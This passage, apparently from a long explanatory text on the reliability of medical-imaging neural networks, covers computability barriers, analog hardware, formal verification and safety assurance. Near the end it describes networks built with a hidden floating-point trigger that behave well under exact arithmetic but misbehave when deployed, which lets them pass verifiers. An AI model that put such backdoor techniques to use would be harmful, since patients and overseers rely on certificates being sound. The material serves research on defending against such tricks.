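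Colbrook and colleagues reply that drawing the training data at random can't remove the barrier, because sampling the data and then running an algorithm would amount to a randomised algorithm, and the theorem already rules those out. Their argument is right if chance affects only which data the algorithm gets for a given problem, but it doesn't show that hard problems are likely. If the two sensitivities in the two-pixel example come from a continuous distribution, they are equal with probability zero, so an algorithm that keeps reading until it sees a difference succeeds with probability 1.

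Engineers build scanners with symmetries that can make two sensitivities exactly equal, so ties aren't always accidental, but both images then explain the measurement equally well. The theorems are about the distance to the mathematically best image, which may differ from the patient's anatomy. If changing the scanner's sensitivity by 2⁻³¹ can move that image from one pixel to the other, the image isn't a reliable guide to the anatomy.

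#### Explaining the failures that people have seen

None of these papers uses its theorems to explain a failure observed in a hospital. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok write that the barrier "may not be connected to today's instabilities", though they think it shows that nobody should expect perfectly accurate networks in every situation. Colbrook's team goes further and presents its theorem as helping to explain why training produces unstable networks. The team cites the fastMRI challenges, where networks invented and erased details, as part of its motivation.

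The team's own FIRENET makes this connection doubtful for MRI. It remained stable with the same image and scanner matrix that they used to test AUTOMAP. An algorithm could therefore compute a stable network for that task, and AUTOMAP's failure needs another explanation. Wu and colleagues, who developed the ACID correction method, also read the theory as showing that reconstruction networks can be computed under some conditions but not others.

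Colbrook and colleagues offer a simpler explanation that doesn't involve computability. Suppose two images are 10 units apart but their measurements differ by only 0.1, and a network reconstructs both images to within 0.1. Its two outputs must be at least 9.8 apart, so a change of 0.1 in the measurements can turn one image into the other. A network becomes unstable like this whenever it is trained to recover details that the scanner barely records. Training against worst-case changes in the measurements doesn't recover those details. If two training images produce identical measurements, the network does best by returning their average, which may be wrong for both patients.

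The mechanism in Bastounis's theorem resembles the failure of the COVID-19 networks, which relied on side markers much as the network in the striped problem relies on its second feature. But the theorem isn't needed to explain that failure, since a network of any other size could have learned the same shortcut.

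## What finite precision and analog hardware change

The theorems about classifiers and training assume that inputs are real numbers with infinitely many digits, but a digital scan is a finite list of whole numbers that a computer can read exactly. Boche and colleagues accept this objection and prove several positive results for whole numbers, but they argue that the difficulty returns if the true problem is continuous. Kutyniok and others have therefore suggested a different kind of hardware.

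### Classifiers on whole numbers

Quantization replaces real numbers with values from a discrete set. Its simplest form, fixed-point quantization, keeps a fixed number of decimal places. With three places, a darkness of 0.63517 becomes 0.635, and multiplying everything by 1,000 turns this into the whole number 635. A program can then easily compute the threshold classifier by comparing the input with 500, and its answer is correct even when the input is exactly 500.

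Boche and colleagues show that every classifier on a bounded set of whole-number inputs is computable, because a program can look up the correct class in a table.

Such a table is realistic for the toy network. With 8 bits per measurement, diameter and darkness can each take 256 values, so there are 65,536 possible moles. A dermatologist who spent ten seconds on each could fill in the table in about 182 hours. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, has 150,528 brightness values. With 8 bits each, there are 256^150,528 possible images, or about 10^362,507. Even a table for black-and-white images of 17 by 17 pixels would need about 10^87 entries, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

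The table also has to contain the right labels, and the proof doesn't show how to find them. The proof applies equally to a table filled with random labels. By the same reasoning, the function that returns 1 if P equals NP and 0 otherwise is computable, because it is one of two constant functions, although nobody knows which.

So "computable" here means only that a correct program exists. That program may be far shorter than the table. Training a network is an attempt to find such a program, but the theorem is no evidence that a particular trained network is correct.

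Type 1 failure can also occur for whole numbers if there is no limit on their size. One example is the halting problem, where n is in class 1 if program n eventually stops and in class 2 otherwise. Boche and colleagues expect such failures to be much rarer than with real numbers, because a computer can always tell whether two whole numbers are equal.

### Relearning a network from its outputs

Boche and colleagues concluded that no algorithm can recover every network with real-valued weights from examples of its behaviour. Their Theorem 4.9 shows that recovery is possible when the weights and inputs are integers. For any architecture and any number of examples, a single algorithm can recover the function of every such network exactly on all integer inputs, provided it is given a suitable data set for that network.

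The theorem allows someone who already knows the network to choose the data set, and the proof uses this to encode all the weights in a single input. Suppose the weights are 2, 0 and 1. The person choosing the data computes 2² × 3⁰ × 5¹ = 20 and supplies an example with the input 20. The algorithm factorises 20 and recovers the weights from the exponents. Negative weights need a slightly different code. The algorithm doesn't use the network's output for this input or any of the other examples, so it gets no information from the network's behaviour.

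The concession has a logical reason. Under the negative theorem, even the best data set fails for some network, so the theorem's negation only requires one good data set for each network. But the negative theorem also restricts the inputs to a bounded region, while Theorem 4.9 allows whole numbers of any size. If real-valued inputs could also be any size, and the data set contained at least as many input values as the network has weights, someone could use the weights as inputs and the algorithm could copy them. Part of the contrast between the theorems therefore comes from the range of the inputs rather than from rounding.

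A hospital could not use this trick. An 8-bit colour image of the size above holds about 1.2 million bits, so it would take 167 images to specify a network with 25 million 8-bit weights. The images would look like noise, and whoever made them would already have to know the weights.

Theorem 4.10 does not need the concession and applies to any data set that an integer network has produced. The algorithm uses the same one-by-one search as for approximate recovery, but with whole numbers it can match every training example exactly. The activation function must turn whole numbers into whole numbers, as the ReLU does. The guarantee covers only the training examples, not the new patients for whom a hospital needs one. Boche and colleagues point out that if the set of possible inputs is finite, the training data could include all of them. For images, that would again mean about 10^362,507 examples.

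### Does the rounded problem match the real one?

Rounding a continuous problem may change its answers. A perfect exit flag would detect this by returning 1 when an estimate is within the tolerance ε of the true value and 0 otherwise. In Proposition 4.13 of the same paper, the estimate of f(x) is the value of f at the whole number nearest to x. According to the proposition, if f is not computable, no program can compute the flag for every x once ε is small enough.

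The proposition as stated has an exception. The function that rounds every number to the nearest whole number jumps at each half, so it is not computable. But rounding its input first does not change its value, so a program that always returns 1 is correct. The proposition holds if we also require that rounding changes the value of f for at least one computable input. It then holds for computable functions too, even where rounding does little harm. For example, with f(x) = x and ε = 0.25, the flag would have to jump at x = 3.25, although rounding never changes the value by more than 0.5.

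The proposition therefore rules out a perfect check, but a cautious check is often easy. In the toy network, rounding to 8 bits moves each measurement by at most 1/510, or about 0.002, and the score by at most 0.008. Every mole whose score is further than that from zero keeps its class, including the mole with a darkness of 0.63, whose score was −0.01. The program can issue a warning for scores closer to zero.

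This calculation requires a formula, which we have for the network but not for how the correct diagnosis depends on the mole itself. We therefore can't calculate whether the photograph preserved everything relevant. Shrinking the picture may matter more than rounding the brightness. Suppose the clinic reduces a photograph from 2,240 pixels across to 224, so that each new pixel averages 100 old ones. A dot that fills one old pixel and is 40 brightness levels darker than its surroundings changes the average by 0.4 levels, and rounding can erase it. The clinic would have to compare diagnoses from small and large images to find out whether such dots matter.

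#### When the true problem is discrete

Board positions, DNA sequences and the clinic's yes-or-no referral rule are discrete, so the computer receives the exact problem without rounding. In their earlier paper on inverse problems, Boche and colleagues observe that superhuman performance seems to occur mainly on discrete problems such as chess and Go. This fits their theory, but games also have exact rules and allow unlimited practice, which could also explain the performance. The same paper lists protein folding among the successes of deep learning, even though a protein's shape is continuous.

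People can also make a problem discrete by convention. If the guideline tells radiologists to round a nodule's diameter to whole millimetres, a program can apply the 6-millimetre rule exactly to the rounded value, although the original measurement is still uncertain.

Boche and colleagues reply that restricting the inputs to exact fractions has limited effect, because numbers such as π and √2 still appear within the calculation. A program that compares √2 × √3 with √6 digit by digit will never find a difference, but no finite number of matching digits proves that they are equal. Algebra proves it here, since both squares are 6, but not every calculation has such a shortcut.

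A digital computer can also keep as many digits as a calculation needs and report a guaranteed error bound. Böck and colleagues note that modern languages for scientific computing provide some of the basic tools, such as Julia's integers of unlimited size. In 2025 they knew of no comprehensive software of this kind in ordinary engineering use.

### A machine that handles real numbers exactly

In 1989 Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Steve Smale described the theoretical Blum–Shub–Smale (BSS) machine. Like the real RAM, it stores real numbers exactly, compares them in one step, and adds and multiplies them without rounding. If its memory cells can hold only 0 and 1, it is equivalent to a Turing machine.

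The threshold classifier is therefore as easy for a BSS machine as for the real RAM, because the BSS machine's definition assumes the jump that a Turing machine can't compute. As *Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions* (2026) points out, the machine has a built-in discontinuous function that returns 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others.

Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2025) prove in *Inverse problems are solvable on real number signal processing hardware* that the machine can also reconstruct images. For real-valued data, one BSS machine solves every problem of a given size in two of the standard versions of compressed sensing. In the two-pixel example, it compares the sensitivities a₁ and a₂ and puts all the brightness in the pixel with the higher sensitivity. If they are equal, it can choose either pixel. For larger images, they rewrite the task as minimising a polynomial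 under polynomial constraints, a problem that a BSS machine can solve with a method that goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski.

The method is far too slow to use. Even for an image with 20 pixels, the bound on the number of steps is more than 10^130. Faster methods may exist, since the proof only had to show that some method works.

The result also doesn't fully cover MRI, where the data are complex numbers. The size of the complex number 3 + 4i is √(3² + 4²) = 5, but a BSS machine can't compute square roots exactly, so Boche and colleagues replace this size with 3 + 4 = 7. The number 5 still has size 5, so two pixels that look equally bright in an ordinary MRI picture can be assigned different sizes. They also offer a polynomial that approximates the original sizes, but they have no bound on how far the resulting image may be from the original solution. A Turing machine can approximate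 square roots to any accuracy.

#### Exact arithmetic on inexact inputs

The advantage disappears if the BSS machine receives only approximations of its inputs. Colbrook's theorem on training covers this case, as does related work that Boche and colleagues cite. In the two-pixel example, even with exact arithmetic, the machine can't determine which sensitivity is larger if every approximation so far is 1.

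Boche and colleagues reply that supplying the inputs this way neglects the machine's main strength, its ability to store and process real numbers without error. That describes the mathematics fairly, but a hospital has to measure its scanner's sensitivities, and storing a measured value exactly doesn't remove the measurement error.

### Physical devices have noise

An analog computer represents numbers by physical quantities, such as voltages. In principle, it could use a sensor's voltage directly, without converting it to digits. Analog hardware therefore seems to be the most promising way to build something like a BSS machine, but this depends on how exactly a voltage can represent a number.

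Exact real numbers are powerful because a single one can hold an infinite amount of information. For example, the nth binary digit of Specker's number s is 1 if program n halts and 0 otherwise. A BSS machine with s in its memory could solve the halting problem by reading the digits. A circuit that stored s as a voltage between 0 and 1 volt would need noise below about a trillionth of a volt to read the 40th digit, and each further digit would halve that limit.

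Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, conclude that this extra power is an artefact of unphysical assumptions. A computation that has to withstand arbitrarily small disturbances has exactly the power of a Turing machine. They reach the same conclusion for Claude Shannon's 1941 model of an analog computer, which connects units that add, multiply and integrate over time. On a closed, bounded domain, it can compute the same real functions as a Turing machine if it is allowed more time to give more precise answers. Those functions are continuous, so this analog computer can't compute a non-constant classifier on an interval either.

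Mathematics alone can't rule out a physical device that computes things no digital computer can. But if someone built one, its users often couldn't check its answers. For example, no digital computer could confirm all of the device's correct answers about programs that never stop, so the guarantee would be only as reliable as the physical theory behind the device.

Quantum computers don't change what is computable. An ordinary computer can simulate one by keeping track of all its amplitudes, the numbers that describe its state. 50 quantum bits have about 10^15 amplitudes, so the simulation is slow, but it works to any desired accuracy. A quantum computer may solve some problems, such as factoring large numbers, much faster, but it can't remove a barrier that holds for Turing machines with unlimited time.

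### The case for new hardware

The advocates differ in how much they claim. In *Reliable AI*, a set of lecture slides, Kutyniok (2024) wrote that "reliability for certain problem settings requires novel hardware", and listed neuromorphic computing (hardware modelled on the nervous system), biocomputing and quantum computing as possible developments. The theorem on the same slide is about BSS machines, not any of these three types of computing.

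The full paper is more careful. Boche and colleagues state that no real device corresponds to a BSS machine, that the model is unsuitable for judging current analog hardware, and that researchers still have to study the effects of noise. They use the model as an upper limit on what analog hardware can do. If even a BSS machine can't solve a problem, analog hardware is unlikely to solve it, but a positive result shows only what an ideal device could do. This use of the model is reasonable, but it doesn't support the claim that reliability requires new hardware.

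In *The Shared Prosperity Internet*, which Boche co-wrote, Cabrera, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) raise the open question of whether alternatives such as BSS machines could help with non-computable tasks. They "postulate" that analog designs could be more trustworthy than digital ones in specific respects, but acknowledge that noise and integration with existing systems would remain a challenge. They are more definite about energy, describing analog and biological systems as promising thousandfold savings.

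Energy and speed are also the main reasons companies and laboratories build such devices. Ulmann and colleagues, some of whom work for the analog computer maker anabrid, describe existing programmable machines, and chips that solve some equations in microseconds. For neural networks, much of the work is on memory cells that store a weight as an electrical conductance and multiply by it in place, which avoids moving data back and forth. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) describes such cells as promising but lists obstacles to building large, reliable systems.

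Limited precision is one of these hurdles. In designs that Ulmann and colleagues describe, each cell has a small number of distinguishable states, for example 16 (4 bits), compared with 256 brightness levels in an ordinary photograph. Engineers can combine several cells to represent a number more precisely, but the number is still quantized.

The cells also differ from one another and drift over time, so developers can't train a network once and copy its weights to every chip. They have to train or adjust it on each chip, and may have to repeat this as the chip changes. A hospital with ten such chips would in effect have ten slightly different networks, and testing one would not fully cover the others.

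Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that the order of operations can change the result on analog hardware such as BrainScaleS-2, a neuromorphic chip. Saturation alone can cause this. If a circuit can't represent values above 10, (8 + 5) − 6 gives 4, while 8 + (5 − 6) gives 7. Rounding on digital computers can also make the order matter, but a programmer can calculate a bound on the error in advance.

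Of the remedies Klein compared, adding noise during training worked best. It worked only when the training noise resembled the noise during use, which can change with temperature. Such a change is in effect a distribution shift inside the computer. Varying the strength of the training noise made the networks more stable.

In experiments with light-based hardware, Klein also used noise in the light as the source of random numbers for a network that estimates its own uncertainty. Such a device could help a doctor decide which answers to check, but its estimates are statistical and lack the guaranteed accuracy that a BSS machine would offer in theory.

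## What can be proved about a network once it is trained

Theorems about training cover whole classes of problems, including the hardest ones, whereas a hospital has one finished network to check. The statement "this network refers every mole in this range" is either true or false, whatever happened during training. If a proof fails, the hospital can retrain the network or send the patient to a doctor.

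The computability barrier also doesn't apply to a trained network. Its weights and the limits of the range are exact fractions, so a verifier can check whether two numbers are equal without relying on approximations. For a ReLU network and a range with straight boundaries, an algorithm can always find a proof or a counterexample, although this can take a long time.

### Splitting into cases

The toy network computes the score z = 2h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 from a mole's diameter x₁ and darkness x₂, where h₁ = max{0, x₁ + x₂ − 1} and h₂ = max{0, x₂ − x₁}.

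Suppose the clinic can measure darkness to within 0.02, but the diameter of an irregular mole only to within 0.1. The first patient's mole had a measured diameter of 0.6 and a measured darkness of 0.7, so its true diameter is between 0.5 and 0.7 and its true darkness is between 0.68 and 0.72. The clinic wants a proof that z is above zero for every combination of diameter and darkness in these ranges.

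In this range x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at least 0.18, so the first neuron is always on. The second can be on or off, because x₂ − x₁ runs from −0.02 to 0.22. That leaves two cases:

- If the second neuron is on, z = x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.5. The lowest value, at a diameter of 0.5 and a darkness of 0.68, is 0.04.
- If it is off, z = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.5. The diameter is then at least as large as the darkness, so both are at least 0.68 and z is at least 0.22.

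Both minimums are positive, so the network refers every mole in the range. A negative minimum would have given the clinic a specific mole as a counterexample. The network is linear within each case, so standard methods find the minimum quickly. But k undecided neurons can produce 2ᵏ cases, which is about a billion for 30 neurons.

### Propagating bounds

A faster method computes a range for each neuron and passes it on to the next layer. Here h₁ lies between 0.18 and 0.42, and h₂ between 0 and 0.22. The score is therefore at least 2 × 0.18 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.14. This bound is too low to prove the claim because it combines the minimum values of h₁ and h₂, which no mole has together, since h₁ is smallest at a diameter of 0.5 and h₂ is zero only at diameters of 0.68 or more.

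Verifiers can avoid much of this loss by passing on formulas instead of numbers. For any α between 0 and 1, max{0, t} is at least αt. Replacing h₂ with α(x₂ − x₁) therefore gives a linear lower bound on the score, whose minimum over the range is −0.14 + 0.18α. Setting α = 0 gives the earlier result, while α = 1 gives the exact minimum, 0.04, without splitting.

This would be harder if h₂ had a negative weight in the score, because the verifier would then need a line above max{0, t}. The best line over this range gives 0.018 at t = 0, where the true value is 0, and such errors accumulate over many layers. The leading tools therefore use branch and bound. They split the problem in two at one neuron, compute quick bounds for both halves, and split again only where the bounds are still too weak.

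A check that takes even less computation uses a single number for the whole network. The first layer of the toy network can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most √2 and the second by at most √5, so the score changes by at most √10, or 3.16, times the distance. A score of 0.2 therefore stays positive within a distance of 0.2/3.16 = 0.063. Murray (2026) notes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that such checks take milliseconds per input and that researchers have applied them to models with a billion parameters. The checks usually overestimate how sensitive a network is, so they fail to prove many guarantees that are true.

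### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing doesn't look inside the network at all. It adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent class. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that this class stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel, p₁ is the probability of the most frequent class, and p₂ is the probability of the second most frequent. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. If σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

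For a given p₁, the network whose majority vote can be changed by the smallest shift of the image is one with a flat boundary between the classes. If 99 percent of the noisy copies fall on one side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the image, which is 1.16 for this noise. Moving the image that far puts it on the boundary and makes the vote a tie.

The radius is a Euclidean distance over all pixels together. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 1.16 spread evenly over every pixel's three colour values alters each value by 0.003, less than the step between adjacent levels on a 256-level scale. A change of the same size confined to one value could turn it from 0 to 1.

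Nobody knows p₁ exactly, so software estimates it from samples. If the network assigns all of 1,000 noisy copies to the same class, we can be 99.9 percent confident that p₁ is above 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies agree, the radius is 1.9. The guarantee covers only the majority vote, not the original network's answer for a single image. Noise of 0.5 is half the full brightness range, so the network must learn to classify very grainy pictures, which lowers its accuracy.

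### Which networks verifiers can handle

An annual competition tests verification tools on shared problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results:

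| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Road signs, mostly with weights of 1 or −1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGG-16, ordinary photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

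Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The transformers are tiny, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The 18 problems for VGG-16, a large network, include some in which only a single pixel changes. Participants also vote on which benchmarks count in the main track, and some benchmarks leave out easy problems, so the overall success rate of 94 percent doesn't predict how well a tool would do on a hospital's network.

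None of the competition's 30 benchmarks uses medical images. VGG-16 comes closest in scale, with colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. The closest in subject is a benchmark of small text classifiers that screen a chatbot's input, partly on medical questions. For each sentence, its makers generated rewordings, turned each into a list of 30 numbers, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer at every point in the smallest box containing those lists. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662, even though the developers had trained the classifiers against such changes. Some of the counterexamples may be harmless, since a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence.

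Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. The organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. Nobody refuted any of them, so ACT got full marks, but the rules didn't require proofs that another program could check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal. The runner-up, vibecheck, made no errors in the competition, although its two developers had built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

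#### The cost of certified training

Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose. In certified training, the loss includes the worst score that bound propagation can't rule out near each image. Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained with a recent method of this kind. The three narrower ones did as follows on 10,000 test images each:

| Images | Permitted change per pixel | Correct | Correct and proved stable | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
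|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinarily trained networks classify well over 90 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so certified training lowers accuracy by roughly ten percentage points when the guarantee covers changes of two brightness levels, and by more than 30 when it covers changes of eight. The comparison is rough because the best ordinary networks also have different architectures.

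A wider network for changes of two levels was more accurate, at 85.4 percent, but the verifier proved only 60.3 percent of images correct and stable and left 14.3 percent undecided. If all the undecided images were stable, the share that is both correct and stable would be 74.6 percent for the wider network and 72.6 percent for the narrower one. So the wider network may be more stable, and the verifier may be too slow to prove it. Across all six networks, the undecided problems alone took almost 35 days of computing.

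### Why verification is hard in the worst case

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a given range is NP-complete, because a network can represent a logical formula. For example, the formula "(x or y) and (not x or y)" can be represented with two inputs that vary between 0 and 1. The term max{0, 1 − x − y} is zero when the first bracket is true, and max{0, x − y} is zero when the second is. For each variable we add a term such as x − max{0, 2x − 1}, which is zero only at 0 and 1. The sum of all the terms can reach zero exactly when some setting of the variables makes the formula true. A verifier that was fast on all networks could therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

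The competition used 100 networks of this kind, with up to 100 variables, to detect faulty tools. Four tools solved them all, so an NP-complete problem can still have many manageable instances.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that verification is NP-complete even for networks with four inputs and at most four neurons per layer. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), verification also remains hard in the worst case after random noise is added once to the weights, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly. Proving a property for a whole range of weights, as one would want for an analog chip whose weights drift, is harder still.

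#### Networks applied repeatedly

Some systems repeatedly run the same network on its own output, for example when it controls a device in small time steps. Bournez and colleagues show that a fixed network with four neurons per layer can simulate any Turing machine when run this way.

The network stores the machine's tape as a single number in base 4, writing each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The tape 011 becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 0.484 in decimal. Numbers that start with the digit 1 lie between 0.33 and 0.5, and those that start with 3 lie between 0.83 and 1. ReLU neurons can read the first digit by computing a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 in the gap between 0.5 and 0.83. Ordinary binary would leave no gap, and a continuous function can't jump from 0 to 1.

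Most numbers between 0 and 1 don't encode a tape, but a verifier has to consider every input in a range. The network therefore uses one of its four values as an error flag. This value rises above zero when the simulation reads an invalid digit and stays there, so such inputs can't produce false results.

The question is whether a network that starts somewhere in a given range ever reaches another range. With no limit on the number of steps, this is as hard as the halting problem, so no program can answer it for all such networks. With a limit, the problem is decidable. It is NP-complete if the limit is small enough to run through step by step, and NEXP-complete if the limit can be exponentially large, such as a number with 100 digits. NEXP is the much larger class of problems whose proofs may take exponential time to check.

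The undecidability result doesn't affect a diagnostic classifier that runs once per image. It also assumes exact real numbers, whereas a computer with finite memory has finitely many states. In principle, one could run the computer until a state repeats, but that could take far longer than anyone can wait.

#### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness doesn't determine how slow the best algorithm must be, so researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It states that satisfiability with n variables and at most three variables per clause takes at least 2^(βn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed β above zero. AI systems refuted it in October 2026. OpenAI announced an algorithm on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented another a day later. In both algorithms' running times, the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed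 positive multiple of n. Both results have proofs in the proof checker Lean.

If the hypothesis were false, NP-hardness results would still hold and P versus NP would remain open. An algorithm could refute the hypothesis without running in polynomial time, for example by taking 2^√n steps.

The lower bounds on running time that assumed ETH have lost their support. For networks, the clearest examples come from Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions on which it is linear, and the simplest verifier goes through them all. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons, there can be up to 166,751 regions for three inputs and about 19 trillion for ten. Froese and colleagues had shown that, under ETH, no method could do essentially better than this enumeration. The bound covered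 these tasks:

- deciding whether the output is ever positive
- deciding whether the output takes every possible value
- approximating the largest output
- computing the Lipschitz constant, the factor by which the network can stretch distances

It also covered the related geometric problem of whether one zonotope (a kind of symmetric polytope) contains another. A theorem in *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely* (2024) also relies on ETH, but it concerns training.

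These bounds may still be true, because the refutation removes their premise but doesn't provide a faster verifier. Froese and colleagues also proved results that don't need ETH, including NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness. W[1]-hardness means, roughly, that a small number of inputs doesn't make the problem easy. This rests on a weaker assumption that nobody has refuted, though ETH was one of the main reasons to believe it.

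Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm performs an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger formula, so the algorithm will make no practical difference to hospitals.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Most verifiers' proofs assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after every step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ evaluates to 0 from left to right, because 2⁵³ + 1 has too many digits to store exactly. Subtracting 2⁵³ from itself before adding 1 gives 1.

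Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that use such differences as a hidden trigger, behaving well in exact arithmetic but misbehaving on particular hardware or software. Every verifier they tested approved properties that the running network violated. A proof about the network in exact arithmetic isn't enough if someone with a motive to cheat supplied the weights.

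False certificates seem to be a much smaller danger for networks that were not built to fool a certifier. Murray tested a certifier that had been formally proved correct on three image classifiers. There were false certificates, but the changes that exposed them measured between 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard sizes of 0.14 to 0.3, a search found no false certificate for any test image.

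Murray then altered the networks by adding a huge constant to the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but in single precision it erases small signals, because the representable numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart. If the toy network added a million to its score and subtracted it again, the mole's score of 0.02 would become exactly 0, and the patient would go home instead of being referred. One altered network still classified 98.33 percent of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 98.40 percent before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. The corresponding numbers for two other data sets were 204 and 370.

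Verifiers can account for rounding. Murray's new certifier adds a bound on the total rounding error to its check, and it rejected every certificate that a counterexample had refuted. It still takes milliseconds per image and rejects few true certificates on most of the models. It works only on a limited class of networks, which excludes those with convolutional layers.

Checking the actual program code is harder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports a set of tests of general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks. ESBMC made no mistakes but left 750 tasks undecided. CBMC solved 371 and raised 121 false alarms. PeSCo solved 49 but confirmed ten properties that didn't hold, which is a more dangerous error than a false alarm.

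### Stable around a wrong answer

Even without rounding errors, a robustness certificate guarantees only that the network assigns the same class to all images close to a given one, and that class may be wrong. "Certified accuracy" counts only correct classifications, but computing it requires knowing the correct class, which nobody knows yet for a new patient's image.

The certified region also leaves out many changes that matter. In the COVID-19 networks, the side marker on the X-ray affected the prediction. Blacking out a marker made of 200 white pixels moves the image a distance of √200, or about 14, far outside the certified radius of 1.16. Such a network could have valid certificates for every X-ray and still rely on the marker.

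A larger region can make things worse. Suppose a smoothed classifier returns "healthy" for a grey-scale X-ray with a certified radius of 1.16. A small lesion of 5 by 5 pixels, each 0.2 brighter than before, changes the image by a distance of √25 × 0.2 = 1. This is within the radius, so the certificate proves that the classifier still returns "healthy" and misses the lesion. Limiting the change to one or two brightness levels per pixel avoids this problem, but the certificate then covers little more than invisible noise.

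Verifiers can also check whether a network agrees with medical knowledge, if someone can write that knowledge as a formula. A doctor might require that a darker or larger mole never gets a lower score, other things being equal. In the toy network, a verifier can prove this for darkness over all possible moles, but for diameter it finds a counterexample. A mole with a darkness of 0.6 and a diameter of 0.05 scores 0.05 and gets a referral, while an equally dark mole with a diameter of 0.15 scores −0.05 and doesn't. The clinic needs no diagnosed patients to find this medical error. In the competition, tools refuted all 50 properties in a benchmark of this kind for aircraft collision networks.

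This works well for measurements with known meanings, but nobody has a formula for "contains a tumour" in terms of pixels, which is why the hospital needs the network.

### Assurance of the whole system

Safety engineers often assume that a component will fail. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that critical computer systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion uses. A run of n trials without a failure supports a failure rate below about 3/n, so testing alone would take about three billion trials. Engineers get the confidence that testing can't provide from understanding in detail how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider currently infeasible for neural networks. They therefore want safety arguments to depend as little as possible on the network.

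Engineers' main tool is a guard, a simpler component that checks the network's output and can override it. Suppose a network recommends insulin doses. A short conventional program can cap each dose according to the patient's weight and recent doses, and engineers can verify that program with established methods. The system then can't give a dose above the cap, however badly the network fails. The network can still recommend too little insulin, so the designers need a separate safeguard, such as an alarm for high blood sugar.

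Diagnosis from images is a harder case, because a guard that checks for missed tumours has to recognise tumours itself. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards which must perceive the world will often need machine learning too. They suggest using several different systems, limiting each to narrow conditions, and adding further layers of protection. A second network helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each network misses one tumour in 100 and their errors are independent, both miss one tumour in 10,000. If they share half of their misses because they learned from similar images, both miss one in 200.

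Doctors are also part of the system, and in the experiments they often followed the machine's wrong predictions. So a safety argument can't assume that a human reader will catch the network's errors. The hospital has to measure how often readers catch them when using this network in their normal work.
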